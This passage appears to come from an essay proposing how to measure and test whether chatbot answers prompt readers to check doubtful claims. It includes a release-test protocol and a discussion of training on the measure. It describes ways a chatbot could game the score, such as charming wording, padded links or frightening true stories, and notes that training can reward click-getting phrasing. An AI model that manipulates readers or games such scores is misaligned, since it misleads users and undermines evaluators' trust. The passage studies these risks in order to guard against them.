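The same hedge can help one reader and harm another. Suppose both see a 20 percent chance that a claim is wrong and would lose 10 units by acting on it if it is. One reads quickly and knows where to look, so a check takes effort worth 1 unit and catches 80 percent of errors, for an average gain of 0.6 units. The other reads slowly and can't get past a journal's paywall, so a check takes effort worth 2 units and catches 30 percent of errors, for an average loss of 1.4 units. Stating the weakness in the answer, as the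 "one small trial" answer does, helps both readers. Testers should also report results for people with different levels of education, language skills and access to sources.

Tracking what people check can reveal what worries them, including their health and debts. The extension that Elangovan and colleagues built recorded whole conversations and by default sent them to a model from a different company. Participants had agreed to this, but only 45 of the 134 eligible people installed it properly and completed both weeks. People who complete such a study may be less concerned about privacy or more patient than most users. A tester can reduce the intrusion by storing only the type of page someone visited, not its address.

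It is also unclear whether a chatbot should try to change what readers do, even for their own good. The "one small trial" answer changes behaviour by giving the reader a reason, and it would work just as well if the reader knew why the chatbot had chosen it. But a chatbot could also tell a true story about someone who was poisoned by a different supplement. Readers would rush to check, and every checking score might improve if the claim were wrong, yet the story would mislead them about this supplement. A score based on checks doesn't distinguish between the two methods, so someone has to judge what the answer leads readers to believe.

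Readers should also be free not to check. An adult who understands the evidence is weak may still decide the supplement is worth $20. The browser extension let people pause it or adjust its sensitivity, and a chatbot could offer similar settings.

### Four uses and the evidence they need

| Use | Evidence needed | Sensible response to a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Research measure | Randomly assigned wordings and enough readers | Study the wording further |
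| Release test | Signs that the score predicts which errors users will accept | Delay or change the release |
| Monitor after release | Consistent logs and a regular sample of answers with known truth | Investigate |
| Training reward | Gains that last with new people, topics and listeners | Stop or change the training |

Researchers can use the measure now, since an experiment needs only a fair comparison between wordings, and a mistake mostly wastes time. A release test needs stronger evidence behind it, because a company may delay a product or reassure the public based on the result. Nobody has yet shown that models with better scores later mislead fewer users, which would help. Until then, a lab could investigate further when a model scores worse than the previous one. After the failed update, OpenAI committed to blocking releases on the basis of imperfect measures or testers' judgment,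 even when user tests look good.

A monitor has plenty of data but usually doesn't know which answers are wrong. If clicks on links fall after an update, the answers may be better, the tone may be more soothing, or the company may have moved the links. A monthly sample of answers checked by experts would help separate these explanations. A company shouldn't plant errors in answers to real users to get this information, because some users would act on the errors.

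A training reward needs the strongest evidence because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including behavior that exploits weaknesses an ordinary test might never reveal. A small flaw in the scoring can then affect how the model behaves in millions of conversations.

### A protocol

A release test could work as follows.

1. An outside team picks 120 questions that no lab has seen, ranging from film dates to drug doses. For each, it writes a main claim and a file of evidence. Half the claims are wrong. Some of these are mistakes that chatbots have really made, and others are errors the team plants, with a clue in the file that a careful reader could notice.
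2. The chatbot first estimates the chance that each claim is wrong. In a separate conversation, it writes an answer that makes the claim, with whatever doubt and detail it chooses. The team writes a baseline answer that states the strength of the evidence and the chatbot's confidence.
3. Reviewers mark each answer for literal truth. A small group of readers, who take no further part, describe what they understood from it, and the reviewers mark that for truth too. Both marks stay separate from the checking score, so that a chatbot can't make up for a false statement by prompting checks.
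4. Each participant sees 12 answers in random order, with three right and three wrong claims in each wording. They earn money for good decisions and can stop early to save time. Another group sees only one wording, to show whether a hedge on one answer affects the next.
5. Participants may search wherever they like. Software logs the type of page they visit, and they report any other checks and whether they accept or reject the claim. The team tells a randomly chosen quarter of an extra group to check everything, which gives an estimate of d.
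6. Each round uses new participants. A further group uses the chatbot for three weeks before the test, so that its habits have time to affect them.
7. The team publishes v1, v0, d, the time spent and the accuracy of final decisions, for each group of readers. It also reports expected loss for a range of costs, which it chooses before seeing the results.

If people's habits vary as much as they did in the browser-tracking experiment, about 170 participants would be enough to detect a five-point change in v1 or v0, and about 340 to detect one in the gap. At three minutes per answer and $15 an hour, the main group of 340 would cost about $3,000, not counting fees, bonuses, the extra groups or the experts' time. Participants who keep finding errors may become warier than they are at home, so a smaller group should see wrong claims at about the chatbot's normal rate. Everyone should get the correct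 answers at the end.

Before scoring a real chatbot, the team should try to game the test. It can write one set of answers that hedges everything, one padded with irrelevant links, one written to charm the reader, and one that tells frightening but true stories. The test isn't ready if any set scores better than the baseline.

### Whether to train on it

The strongest reason to keep the measure out of training is that a lab needs at least one test its model hasn't learned to pass. If a model has been trained on checks, a high score could mean that it conveys doubt well or that it has learned wording that gets clicks. The experiments on approval make the second possibility realistic. Wei and colleagues also found damage to models' ability to recognize their own inventions, which suggests that the harm could spread beyond tone.

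Leaving checks out of the reward still affects readers' behaviour, because labs already train on what people like, and people often like reassurance. A reward for well-placed doubt would counter that. Training with simulated listeners has also helped real people reject wrong answers, and safeguards can reduce the side effects. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a few clean examples and penalties for misleading ones. Training a model only to detect fabrications did not reliably help.

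For now, it seems better to train on readers' forecasts, with separate rewards for truth, and to save the test with human checks for judging the result. A click is probably easier to game than an accurate forecast, because it can come from curiosity or fear. A lab that wants to train on checks could start with a small model and have a different team run the protocol before and after training, with listeners who have never used the model. The case for wider use would be much stronger if readers accepted fewer wrong claims without rejecting more right ones, and if the improvement lasted through several months of use.
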